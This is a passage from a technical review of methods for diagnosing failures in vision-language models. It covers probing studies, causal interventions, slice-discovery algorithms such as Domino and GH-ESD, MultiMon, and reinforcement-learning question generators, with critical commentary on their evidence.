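Fan and colleagues also argue that connectors align vision and language poorly. They compared each visual token with the language model's word embeddings and listed the closest words. Most were fragments unrelated to the picture, though some fitted it, and the list changed when the object's size or background changed. In a two-dimensional map of the vectors, the visual tokens also lay in a different region from the words. But a language model may be able to use a vector that resembles no word, and these models do answer many questions about pictures correctly. To show that this distance causes errors, researchers would have to reduce it and find that the model made fewer errors.

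To test the language model, they replaced the picture with a grid of text, so that the model received the visual information intact. Six language models named the object in the grid between 85 and 100 per cent of the time with one type of background, and between 42 and 98 per cent with another. But none gave the object's coordinates correctly more than 5.5 per cent of the time. A VLM may therefore fail to locate an object even if its encoder and connector work perfectly. This is only suggestive evidence about the language model's weaknesses, because finding a word in a grid is not quite the same skill as finding an object in a picture.

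Fan and colleagues argue from these results that errors accumulate along the pipeline. They also show examples in which a new background or size shifted the encoder's classification and the final answer in the same direction, which makes it plausible that the model inherits some errors from its encoder. To show that errors accumulate, they would need to follow the same images through every stage and check that the model's wrong answers came from images the encoder had represented badly. The probe results also give one score per stage, not separate scores for ordinary and altered images, so a drop at the connector could be just as large for unaltered images.

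### Failing to see, to recognise or to know

A model can perceive a moth correctly and still lack the information about where the species lives. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) separate failures of perception from gaps in knowledge by asking a model a series of questions about each picture. They used pictures of celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings from the PopVQA dataset, and of plants and animals from iNaturalist. They dropped yes-or-no questions and any question that at least one of their four models answered correctly when a white canvas replaced the picture, which left 4,863 questions from PopVQA and 2,116 from iNaturalist.

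The models were Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers ask whether the picture shows the correct entity, such as a pale tussock moth, and then ask about three wrong ones. The model must say yes once and no three times. Random answers would pass about 6 per cent of the time, and a model that always said yes would never pass.
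2. If the model recognises the entity, they damage the picture with increasing blur, noise, compression and loss of resolution. If recognition fails, they keep the first picture on which it did and label it a visual-evidence failure. Pictures in which the model never recognised the entity are labelled "unknown entity".
3. For recognised entities, a language model judges whether the VLM's answer to the original factual question is right.
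4. If the answer is wrong, they ask again and name the entity in the question. A right answer now means that the model knew the fact but could not recall it from the picture. A wrong one means that it probably did not know the fact.

Most failures came after recognition. In 51 to 64 per cent of the iNaturalist cases and about 37 per cent of the PopVQA cases, the models recognised the entity but failed even when the question named it. They did not recognise the entity in 6 to 26 per cent of cases. These proportions come from difficult questions about facts that a picture alone can't supply, so they don't show how often VLMs fail for lack of knowledge in general.

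The labels are also less exact than their names suggest. Naming the entity changes the wording of the question, and rewording alone can change a VLM's answer. Some apparent failures to recall facts may therefore be ordinary effects of rewording. One could control for this by rewording the question without adding the name. Vo and colleagues say that the labels are operational and should not be read as the true causes of errors.

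They then trained probes to predict each result before the model began its answer. One kind of probe used the language model's vectors at the last visual token, and another used those at the last eight tokens of the prompt. The scores in the table are areas under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the four models and multiplied by 100. A higher score means that a probe finds more of the target cases with fewer false alarms. A random probe scores roughly the share of target cases in the data, so each score is hard to interpret without the random baseline beside it.

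| What the probe predicts | Where the best probe reads | Best probe | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the entity | Last visual token | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Whether damage or an unknown entity prevented recognition | Last visual token | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Whether it answers correctly after recognising it | Last eight prompt tokens | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Whether naming the entity would correct a wrong answer | Last eight prompt tokens | 53.5 | 49.8 |

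The score of 97.0 probably overstates how well the probe detects failures to see, because all the pictures in one group had artificial damage and the pictures of unknown entities had none. A probe could separate the two groups by detecting blur or noise, without detecting whether the model recognised the entity. Including damaged pictures that the model still recognised, and damaged pictures of entities it had never known, would test this. Vo and colleagues warn that the result does not mean that naturally occurring visual failures are solved.

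For correct answers, the probe at the last visual token scored only 36.0, far below the 62.7 at the end of the prompt. When the picture comes before the question, as it often does, the vectors at the last visual token can't yet reflect what the question asks, so the low score doesn't mean that vision hardly matters to the answer. In the last row, even the best probe is barely better than chance, so signals read before the model answers hardly distinguish a fact it can't recall from one it never learned.

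Finally, Vo and colleagues used the probes' predictions to choose a remedy. Depending on the predicted failure, GPT-5 repaired the picture, identified an entity the model did not know, put the entity's name into the question to help the model recall a fact, or supplied evidence about a fact the model did not know. When the VLM answered again, its accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. In most settings, the largest part of the gain came from supplied facts, which can help a model whatever caused its first error. The result would support the diagnosis better if the chosen remedy beat a randomly chosen one.

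### Removing an object inside the model

Gupta, Xu and colleagues (*How Do VLMs Fail?*, 2026) interfered with the model while it was answering, rather than predicting its failures. They used Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 3,500 questions from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. GQA breaks every question into operations and marks where the relevant objects are. To name the furniture to the right of a white refrigerator, for example, a model has to find the refrigerator, check its colour, follow the relation to the next object, and name it. The researchers sampled 500 questions for each of seven operations.

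For each question, they identified the visual tokens that covered the relevant object. At one of the language model's 36 layers, they replaced the vectors for those tokens with the average of all the visual tokens' vectors, and left everything else alone. They then measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer $a$ to question $q$ about image $I$ fell:

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \log p(a \mid I,q) - \log p(a \mid I,q;\ \text{object replaced at layer } \ell)$$

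They repeated this at every layer and recorded the largest fall. A fall of 0.98, for example, means that the probability of the correct answer dropped to about 38 per cent of its original value. The table gives the average largest fall separately for questions the model originally answered correctly and those it answered incorrectly.

| Operation | What the model has to do | Accuracy (%) | Fall, right answers | Fall, wrong answers | Failure mode |
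|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select | Find an object | 60.4 | 0.98 | 0.49 | Grounding |
| Relate | Follow a relation to another object | 44.8 | 0.89 | 1.12 | Reasoning |
| Verify | Check a property or relation | 86.4 | 1.13 | 1.00 | Attribute extraction |
| Query | Name a property | 67.4 | 0.92 | 0.76 | Attribute extraction |
| Exist | Say whether something is present | 82.5 | 1.15 | 0.78 | Attribute extraction |
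| Choose | Pick one of the alternatives | 89.4 | 0.31 | 0.28 | Language prior |
| Filter | Narrow the choice by a property | 90.0 | 0.21 | 0.22 | Language prior |

Two further interventions tested how information about the object reached the answer. One stopped the position where the model writes its answer from attending directly to the object's tokens. The other switched off the feedforward network at that position. The feedforward network is the part of each layer that processes each token's vector separately.

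Gupta and colleagues combined the results into four failure modes. In a grounding failure, the model makes too little use of the object. In a reasoning failure, it uses the object but handles the relation badly. In an attribute-extraction failure, it finds the object but does not turn what it found into the right answer. In the fourth mode, the language prior dominates and the object has little effect on the answer.

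The evidence is clearest for grounding failures. For "select" questions, the object mattered much more when the model was right than when it was wrong, with a gap of 0.75 standard deviations. The effect of blocking direct attention did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. This does not show that attention is unimportant, because information can reach the answer through other tokens or at other layers. Grouping the questions by whether the model was right also helps to produce the 0.75 gap, because a right answer is more likely when the object's tokens support it.

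Gupta and colleagues' explanation of reasoning failures conflicts with their own measure. They argue that in "relate" questions the model depends too much on the object, and that access to the correct visual information harms its performance. If so, replacing the object should have made the correct answer more likely when the model was wrong. Instead, it made the correct answer less likely, and by more than when the model was right. The object's tokens were therefore supporting the correct answer on those questions, though not strongly enough. The effect differed between right and wrong answers by only 0.17 standard deviations, or 0.32 when the researchers blocked direct attention, so the two groups overlapped too much for the measure to diagnose an individual error.

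To test the language-prior mode, Gupta and colleagues replaced whole pictures with plain grey or random noise. "Filter" questions kept 66.4 per cent of their original accuracy and "choose" questions 51.1 per cent, compared with 43.3 for "verify" and 32.0 for "relate". In percentage points, however, accuracy fell further on "choose" questions than on "relate" questions, by about 44 points compared with about 30. Accuracy on "choose" questions fell from 89.4 to about 46 per cent, while guessing on a question such as whether a chain is black or yellow would give about 50. The model therefore clearly used the picture when it chose between alternatives. Replacing one object's tokens may have had little effect because other tokens, or earlier layers, had already passed on the information needed to answer.

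Another control replaced the object's vectors with zeros instead of an average. If the failure modes describe the model rather than the method, this choice should not matter much. "Relate" still showed a difference between right and wrong answers, and "filter" still did not. But "exist" and "choose" now showed differences at least as large as the one for "relate", although their assigned modes imply that the object matters about equally whether the answer is right or wrong. Gupta and colleagues prefer the average because they consider it a normal state for the model. It is closer to normal than zeros are, but an average over sky, grass and a refrigerator may not resemble the vector for any real patch. Switching off a feedforward network also puts the model in an abnormal state, since the model never runs without it in normal use.

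The results also changed with the task and the model. On VSR, a test in which the model judges a single spatial relation, such as whether a cat is behind a laptop, the strongest effects came from the feedforward networks at the object's position rather than from late-layer attention. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, "query" and "exist" still had significant effects at the answer position, but "select" and "relate" showed no significant difference under any of the three interventions. Gupta and colleagues suggest that LLaVA's tokens separate objects less clearly, so removing one object's tokens removes less information. Their results support a diagnosis of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on GQA, and parts of it may hold for other models, but they don't show that VLMs in general fail in the same four places.

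### From clean failures to failures under damage

Gupta and colleagues studied errors on intact photographs, so their diagnosis may not apply to errors caused by damage. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* shows why the two kinds of error are hard to connect. GPT-4o sorted errors on clean images into types, such as missing an object or describing it wrongly, without seeing the images. But the blur test used only images on which both models had been right, so the questions they got wrong under blur had no earlier errors to classify. More generally, any accuracy lost to damage comes from questions that the model could answer before. A model whose errors on clear photographs are mostly about colour might fail in fog because it can no longer find the car.

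Step 2 of Vo and colleagues' procedure avoids this problem because it follows the same picture from success to failure. It identifies the damage as the trigger, but it does not show whether the encoder lost the information or the language model failed to use it. Restoring the model's internal vectors from the clean picture does not settle this question if researchers replace everything the language model receives from the damaged picture, including any vectors that extra routes carry into its later layers. Doing so recreates the clean run, so the right answer returns whichever component was at fault.

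A more useful test for the foggy speed sign would be to train a probe on vectors from many damaged signs and then apply it to new ones. If the probe can identify the digit but the VLM can't, the information has survived the encoder and connector, and the language model has failed to use it. If the probe fails, the information may be gone, or it may be in a form the probe can't decode, as with LLaVA-1.5's arrows. Restoring only the tokens that cover the sign would then show whether the answer depends on damage there or elsewhere in the picture. The restored vectors would at least come from a real photograph, although the model wouldn't normally receive a clear sign on a foggy road.

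## How do algorithms look for a cause that many failures share?

Suppose a VLM misreads 1,600 of 10,000 photographs of road signs. An engineer could look through the errors for something they have in common, but this is slow, and people tend to find what they expect. Slice discovery automates the search. A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a property that a person can name, such as "signs in fog". Some algorithms return only groups of examples with many errors, while others return failure hypotheses, which describe in words the kind of input on which the model underperforms.

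### High error and a shared property

A slice discovery algorithm receives a trained model $h$ and examples $X$ with correct labels $Y$. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, define underperformance by comparing a slice with the rest of the data. Let $S=1$ for examples in the slice and $S=0$ for all others, and let $\ell$ be a score such as accuracy. The model underperforms on the slice if

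$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid S=1] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid S=0]-\epsilon$$

The tester chooses the margin $\epsilon$, which Eyuboglu and colleagues set at ten percentage points of accuracy. The algorithm returns a set of functions $\psi^{(1)},\dots,\psi^{(\hat k)}$. Each takes an example with its label and returns 1 for members of one group and 0 for everything else. The algorithm succeeds if, for every true slice $u$, at least one function $v$ picks out that slice with a precision above some threshold $\beta$:

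$$P\big(S^{(u)}=1 \mid \psi^{(v)}(X,Y)=1\big) > \beta$$

Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 road signs are in fog, and the model reads 60 per cent of those correctly and 90 per cent of the rest. The foggy photographs qualify as a slice because accuracy on them is 30 points lower than on the others. Other definitions compare the slice with the whole dataset. The performance gap, for example, is the accuracy on all the data minus the accuracy on the inputs that a failure hypothesis describes. Here it is only 24 points, because the foggy photographs bring the overall accuracy down to 84 per cent. Half of the model's 1,600 errors are on clear photographs, so even a correct hypothesis can leave many failures unexplained.

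*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) points out that an algorithm required only to find high error could return every example the model got wrong, and the engineer would learn nothing new. The examples in a slice must also share a property that a person can name. No formula defines such a property, so algorithms use substitutes, such as similar embeddings or a match with a phrase.

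A group of errors can share an obvious property and still mislead a tester about how often the model fails on images with that property. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, imagine a classifier that is right about 90 per cent of pictures of zebras with people. An error-finding algorithm might return only the other 10 per cent. "Zebras with people" would describe that group perfectly, and the classifier would seem to fail on every such picture. To measure the performance gap, a tester has to collect all the examples that fit the description, including those the model got right.

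Researchers designed most of these algorithms for image classifiers, but a VLM's errors also depend on the question, so a slice might be "questions about small print in blurred pictures". If testers add the blur themselves, they know which pictures are blurred and can compare accuracy on blurred and clear pictures without a search. Slice discovery is more useful when nobody recorded the damage, as in photographs that users send in, or when testers want to know which pictures or questions make a particular kind of damage harmful.

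### Domino groups errors by appearance and type

Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced Domino, an algorithm that has become a standard baseline. It embeds the images, groups them, and then describes the groups.

First, CLIP embeds each image. Because CLIP learned to match images with texts, images that share a describable property should have similar embeddings. If an embedding has more than about 256 numbers, Domino compresses it to 128.

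The second step fits a mixture model, which assumes that every image belongs to one of $\bar k$ hidden groups. Each group $j$ has its own normal distribution of embeddings $z$, its own distribution of correct labels $y$ and its own distribution of the classifier's predictions $h(x)$. Within a group, the model treats these three as independent. Let $w_j$ be the share of images in group $j$, and let $f_j$, $a_j$ and $b_j$ be the group's distributions of embeddings, labels and predictions. The fitting procedure looks for the shares and distributions that maximise the log-likelihood

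$$\log L=\sum_i\log\sum_j w_j\,f_j(z_i)\,\big[a_j(y_i)\,b_j(h(x_i))\big]^{\gamma}$$

The weight $\gamma$ controls the trade-off between coherence and error. At $\gamma=0$, Domino groups images that look alike, without using their labels or predictions. A large $\gamma$ favours groups with the same kind of error, such as a 30 sign read as 80, even if the images have little else in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues used $\gamma=10$ and advise lowering it if the groups look incoherent.

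The prediction needs a large weight, such as $\gamma=10$, because the embedding can otherwise outweigh it. Suppose the classifier has read a 30 sign as 80, an answer it gives half the time in group A and a tenth of the time in group B. The prediction therefore favours group A by a factor of 5, which $\gamma=10$ raises to $5^{10}$, or about 10 million. Now suppose the image lies at the centre of group B and half a standard deviation from the centre of group A in each of 128 dimensions. If the groups are equally spread out, the embedding favours group B by a factor of $e^{16}$, or about 9 million, so the two almost cancel out. With $\gamma=1$, the prediction's factor of 5 would be too small to matter. Eyuboglu and colleagues had seen this problem in a simpler method, which appended the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its output is) to the embedding. The other dimensions probably outweighed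 the loss.

Domino fits 25 groups, including groups on which the classifier does well, and keeps those in which the distributions of predictions and labels differ most. This rule can miss a group that the classifier gets entirely wrong. For example, if half of a group are signs showing 30 that the classifier reads as 80, and the other half are signs showing 80 that it reads as 30, the two distributions are identical. Domino reduces this risk by starting each group from examples with the same label and the same prediction.

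In the third step, Domino describes each group with a phrase. It averages the embeddings in the group, subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose CLIP embedding has the largest dot product with the result. If that class is road signs, the subtraction is meant to remove what all road signs have in common and leave what is distinctive about the group. For ImageNet, each candidate phrase was "a photo of" followed by one of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia, so Domino could return "a photo of fog" but not "a photo of small signs in fog".

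Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model and at least one known slice. They created the slices by making a subgroup rare, mislabelling it, or making a property such as a chest tube correlate with the correct label. Domino identified 36 per cent of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On natural images, its top-ranked description was the slice's name or a synonym in 35 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the type of slice.

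On the slices that came from correlations, a much cruder method did better: sorting the images by correct label and predicted label. This makes sense if the classifier relies on the correlated property. For example, a classifier that detects a collapsed lung by the chest tube used to treat it will label patients without a tube healthy. The group "collapsed lung, predicted healthy" is then almost the same as "collapsed lung without a tube". Sorting finds this group, but a person still has to notice that the tube is missing.

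Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on classifiers of photographs, chest X-rays and brain-wave recordings, but not on VLMs or corrupted images. They used CLIP only as a tool. Domino would be simple to use on a VLM for yes-or-no questions, because these have two labels. For open questions, a tester could label each answer "right" or "wrong", but the labels would then omit the type of error. Corruption could also affect the grouping, since Bao and colleagues found that CLIP's embeddings of corrupted pictures become more alike. Domino might easily find a group of foggy photographs but have trouble separating those with small signs from those with large ones.

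### Spotlight, PlaneSpot and CB-SLICE

Two related algorithms use the analysed model's own representation of each image instead of CLIP's. Spotlight (d'Eon and colleagues, 2021, *The Spotlight*) searches the model's last hidden layer for regions of high average loss, one at a time, and does not describe them in words. PlaneSpot, from Plumb and colleagues, compresses the model's representation to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence as a third, and groups the images that lie close together.

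Spotlight needs a minimum group size, because otherwise it could choose the single worst image. For images, d'Eon and colleagues set the minimum at 2 per cent of the data. In a classifier that predicted gender from faces, Spotlight found separate groups of profile views, young children, and faces in shadow or partly hidden, though the classifier's task involved none of these properties. The shadowed or partly hidden faces are most like the ordinary image damage that VLM tests imitate. The images with the highest individual losses, by contrast, formed no clear pattern.

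Plumb and colleagues compared all three algorithms on classifiers with known weaknesses, which they created by training on wrong labels. They trained 100 classifiers to detect a square in drawings of simple shapes and 65 on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. For the drawings, a weakness counted as found if an algorithm returned groups of images that were each at least 80 per cent relevant and together covered at least 80 per cent of the weakness. For the photographs, both thresholds were 50 per cent.

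| Algorithm | Share of weaknesses found, drawings | Share found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

All three did much worse on photographs, despite the easier standard. Domino overtook Spotlight there, partly because CLIP's embeddings suit photographs better than drawings. The algorithms also found a smaller share of a classifier's weaknesses when it had several, and many of their failures came from merging different weaknesses into one group. They could have the same problem with a VLM that has trouble with blur, fog and small text at once. However, none of the analysed models was a VLM, and the images had no added corruption.

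Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that a description from CLIP may name a property that the analysed model does not use. CB-SLICE avoids this by working only on concept bottleneck models. Such a model first predicts whether each item on a list of concepts is present, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then chooses a class using only those predictions. CB-SLICE takes the images the model got wrong, sets one concept at a time to absent or present, and measures how far the class probabilities move. With $\hat c_i$ as the predicted probability of concept $i$, $\hat y$ as the original class probabilities and $D$ as a measure of the difference between two distributions (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), the concept's score is

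$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D(\hat y_{\hat c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y)+\hat c_i\,D(\hat y_{\hat c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y)$$

CB-SLICE keeps the highest-scoring concepts for each class and groups the misclassified images by the model's predictions of those concepts. It describes each group by the concepts that would most affect an image's group if they were changed.

This ties the description to something the model uses, but the score depends on the model's confidence. If the model is 99 per cent sure that a bird is medium-sized and is wrong, the correction, which sets "medium size" to absent, has a weight of only 0.01. A confident mistake about a concept can therefore score lower than an uncertain one that contributes less to the final error.

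One group in Konforti and colleagues' tests contained land birds that the model had classified as water birds. A water background was not enough to cause this error, since the model classified about 80 per cent of land birds on water correctly, even though the training data mostly showed water birds on water. CB-SLICE also listed "medium size", which the model had wrongly predicted for these birds. About 94 per cent of the birds with that label in the data were water birds.

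Precision at 10 is the share of a group's ten most typical images that belong to the matching slice. On four datasets with known slices, CB-SLICE scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on this measure for models whose two parts were trained together, and Domino scored between 0.41 and 0.86 on the same models. Part of the advantage probably comes from grouping only misclassified images, as Konforti and colleagues note. Every group therefore has an accuracy of zero, so a tester still has to apply CB-SLICE's description to the correctly classified images. The tests did not include image corruptions or generative VLMs, which normally have no such layer of named concepts between the picture and the answer.

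### Starting from a list of properties

An algorithm that groups images first and tries to name the groups afterwards may find a group that no name fits. An algorithm can instead start with a named property, find the images that have it, and check whether the model does worse on them.

In Gannamaneni and colleagues' method, people supply the properties. For a pedestrian detector, safety experts might list age, clothing colour and how much of the person is hidden. CLIP labels every pedestrian for each property, and an algorithm called SliceLine searches for the combinations with the worst results, taking the size of each group into account. Each combination it finds already has a readable description, but the method can't find weaknesses that involve a property missing from the list.

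CLIP's labels are sometimes wrong, which makes a slice look less harmful than it is. In the road sign example, the error rate is 40 per cent in fog and 10 per cent otherwise. Suppose 70 per cent of the photographs that CLIP labels as foggy really are, and 90 per cent of those it labels as clear really are. The error rates for the two labels are then 31 and 13 per cent, so a true difference of 30 points appears as 18. Let $C$ be the label "foggy", $S$ actual fog, $e$ an error, and $p_C$ and $p_{\neg C}$ the shares of correct "foggy" and "clear" labels. Gannamaneni and colleagues recover the true error rate with

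$$p(e\mid S)=\frac{p(e\mid C)\,p_{\neg C}-p(e\mid\neg C)\,(1-p_C)}{p_C+p_{\neg C}-1}$$

which here gives $(0.31\times0.9-0.13\times0.3)/0.6=0.40$.

The formula assumes that the model is equally likely to fail on foggy photographs that CLIP labels correctly and on those it mislabels. This assumption could easily be false for damaged images, because CLIP would probably miss thin fog more often than thick fog, and thin fog also obscures less of the image. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the assumption does not always hold and derived extra terms to correct for it, but estimating those terms requires a lot of human labelling. They applied the method to published computer-vision networks, not to VLMs under controlled corruption.

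### GH-ESD tests hypotheses from a language model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, use a language model to write the list. They analysed object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. Their unit is one object or region, so a missed bicycle is not averaged with ten correctly detected cars in the same picture. The procedure has four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a short description of the task and proposes conditions that might cause failures, such as "bicycle at night".
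2. A VLM describes regions from a sample of the pictures. The language model looks for recurring properties in these descriptions and turns them into further hypotheses.
3. A second prompt asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a marked region fits a hypothesis. The raw scores $z$ for the words "yes" and "no" give a matching score between 0 and 1:

$$c=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

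4. A statistical test checks whether the detector makes more errors on regions with higher matching scores.

The test uses only regions with a matching score above 0.5. It sorts them by score, slides a window along the list and fits a straight line to the errors in each window. A hypothesis passes if the steepest upward slope exceeds 0.2. "Dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" passed, while "very distant cars" failed because the errors showed no consistent trend.

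The test can miss a real weakness or report one that is due to chance. A detector that missed 60 per cent of all bicycles at night and only 10 per cent of objects overall would have a serious weakness at night. The test could miss it, because the errors need not rise with the matching score once the score is above 0.5. Chance can also produce a steep slope in a short window. If five regions have scores of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98, and the detector gets only the last two wrong, the slope is 15, far above the threshold. Zhang and colleagues give five regions as an example of the minimum window. They also tried a stricter test, which requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 and statistical significance. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the looser test, and its results remained stable after a correction for testing many hypotheses.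 Their findings therefore don't seem to depend on the looser test.

To evaluate GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from more than 12,000 pictures of everyday scenes, traffic and faces. Three researchers studied the errors of four detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, and defined 21 slices for each of the two tasks. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to the slices. For detection, the table gives precision at $k$, the share of the $k$ best-matching regions that belong to the expert-defined slice. FACTS groups whole images by their embeddings, so Zhang and colleagues adapted it for this comparison. HiBug2 tags objects and searches for combinations of tags with many errors.

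| Method | First 5 regions | First 10 | First 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS, adapted | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| HiBug2 with GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| HiBug2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

GH-ESD's advantage over HiBug2 is small for the first five regions and grows further down the list. Whole sentences can express relations that tags can't. For example, the tags "bicycle" and "occluded" would leave out the person in "Bicycle partially occluded by a person".

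The benchmark is cleaner than real data because Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' predictions with the correct answer for every object outside the defined slices. This removed unrelated errors that could have suggested false patterns. GH-ESD kept 102 hypotheses, 74 per cent of which matched an expert-defined slice, and they covered 90 per cent of those slices. These figures need some caution because Gemini 2.5 Pro both proposed the hypotheses and judged the matches.

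Most of the useful hypotheses came from the language model's general knowledge. The hypotheses from the task description alone gave a precision at 10 of 0.62, and those from the pictures alone gave 0.21. Hypotheses based on general knowledge are likely to include fog, darkness and hidden objects, but less likely to include the finding by Saxena and colleagues that mild glass blur does more harm than strong glass blur.

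Zhang and colleagues used VLMs for the matching but did not analyse the VLMs' own failures, and they added no damage to the photographs. On damaged images, the matching could fail for the same reasons as the model under study. Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer about the butterflies when the picture moved by two pixels. No VLM could recognise a shift of that size from the shifted picture alone, so GH-ESD also could not test the shift as a hypothesis.

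### MultiMon collects texts that CLIP confuses

The methods described so far all depend on the failures in an existing labelled dataset. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced MultiMon, which needs no labels and can generate new failures. MultiMon looks for pairs of sentences that mean different things but have nearly the same CLIP embedding, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". If a system produces the same picture from both sentences, the picture must be wrong for at least one of them.

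MultiMon compares every pair of sentences in a large collection, such as the captions of COCO's photographs. It keeps the 150 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity among those that a separate language model's embeddings don't rate as similar (a cosine similarity below 0.7). GPT-4 describes the general types of failure these pairs suggest, then writes new pairs for each type. MultiMon checks whether CLIP confuses the new pairs too, counting a pair as a success if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88, a level at which image generators tend to produce pictures that people can't tell apart.

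GPT-4 described 14 types of failure, including negation, quantities and spatial relations. For 12 of them, at least half of the new pairs succeeded. The failures also carried over to complete systems. When Tong and colleagues manually checked five image generators, they found errors on 80.0 per cent of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20.5 per cent of baseline pairs. Language models that were not given the 150 pairs named only 2 of the 14 types. The collected examples therefore mattered much more here than in GH-ESD, perhaps because the weaknesses of CLIP's text encoder are harder to guess than the conditions that make a bicycle hard to see.

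MultiMon analysed part of a VLM, CLIP's text encoder, but did not use perturbations. Its paired sentences differ in meaning, so their embeddings should differ but don't. VisualFLIP tests for the same kind of failure with edited images. To look for failures under rewording, one could reverse MultiMon's criteria and collect sentences that mean the same but have very different CLIP embeddings.

### A model that learns to ask difficult questions

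Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, search directly for questions that a generative VLM gets wrong. They use reinforcement learning, which gives each of a model's outputs a numerical reward and makes the model more likely to produce outputs that earn high rewards. They train a small VLM, the questioner, to write questions about photographs, two per photograph in the main experiments. The VLM under study answers the questions and does not change during training. A third VLM, the verifier, makes the judgements used to calculate the reward.

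During training, an answer counts as wrong if the verifier, a larger VLM called Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking, rejects it. The verifier has no answer key. It receives the photograph, the question and the answer, writes out its reasoning, and then judges whether the question is valid and whether the answer is correct. A valid question is grammatical, stands alone without combining several questions, can't be answered without the image, and has an unambiguous answer.

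Let $V=1$ for a valid question and 0 otherwise, and $C=1$ for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$R=\lambda_{\text{scale}}\,(\delta_{\text{emb}}+\delta_{\text{ifreq}})\,V(1-C)-\lambda_{\text{penalty}}(1-V)$$

The constants $\lambda$ set the sizes of the reward and the penalty. The questioner receives no reward for a valid question that the VLM answers correctly, and a penalty for an invalid question. The reward for a valid question that the VLM answers wrongly increases with two measures of the question's novelty. The term $\delta_{\text{emb}}$ is high if the question's embedding differs from those of earlier questions that the VLM got wrong about the same photograph. The term $\delta_{\text{ifreq}}$ is $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of earlier questions with the same first two words, so it is only 0.01 for the hundredth question that begins with "How many".

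Without the two novelty terms, the questioner kept producing questions that exposed the same weakness and followed a narrow set of templates. The VLM under study got 66.7 per cent of the valid questions wrong. With both terms, the questions became more varied and the failure rate fell to 47.6 per cent.

The table compares the trained questioner with other ways of generating questions. The questioner and the VLM under study both started as Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The questions were about 1,000 unaltered photographs from COCO. ConMe is an earlier method that writes follow-up questions based on the VLM's first answers. Expert iteration repeatedly retrains the questioner on its most successful questions.

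| Source of the questions | Valid questions answered wrongly | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained questioner | 32.2% | 109 |
| Expert iteration | 38.4% | 103 |
| ConMe | 39.9% | 107 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 126 |
| Training on known failures, then reinforcement learning | 50.7% | 109 |

The numbers 126 and 109 count skills, not failures, although Jain and colleagues describe the difference as "16% more failures" in their conclusion. They had a VLM list the skills that each valid question requires, merged similar skills into clusters, and dropped clusters with 20 questions or fewer. A question counted whether or not the VLM under study answered it correctly. Better evidence of new failures comes from 11 skills, including damage detection and part comparison, that only the questioners trained with reinforcement learning covered. The VLM under study failed on about half of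 those questions.

For the scores in the table, Jain and colleagues replaced the verifier with Gemini 3 Flash, which had no part in the training. They also asked people to judge a sample, with five annotations per item. Gemini agreed with them on whether a question was valid in 80 per cent of cases, and on whether an answer was wrong in 75 per cent. Random disagreements would blur the differences between methods rather than create them, but reinforcement learning could favour questions on which the verifier makes mistakes. Using Gemini for the final scores removes mistakes that only the Qwen verifier makes, but not any that the two models share. Jain and colleagues report that their human study confirmed that the gains reflected real failures.

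One of their examples shows why validity is hard to judge. The question begins "What traffic light" and asks for the one directly to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. They present it as a demanding question that combines several skills, but it seems to conflict with the requirements that a question stand alone and have one clear answer. A photograph has no obvious south-west, and it is unclear what kind of answer "what traffic light" calls for.

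The failure rate also depends on the questioner. Qwen3-VL-8B got 29.4 per cent of valid questions wrong when the trained questioner had 3 billion parameters and 39.0 per cent when it had 7 billion. The questioner looks for hard cases, so these rates do not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. The same limit applies to failure rates for single skills. The three VLMs tested failed on between 41 and 60 per cent of the smaller questioner's questions about recognising traffic signs. To find out whether traffic signs are a real weakness, a tester would need to compare failure rates on ordinary questions about them with failure rates on ordinary questions about other things.

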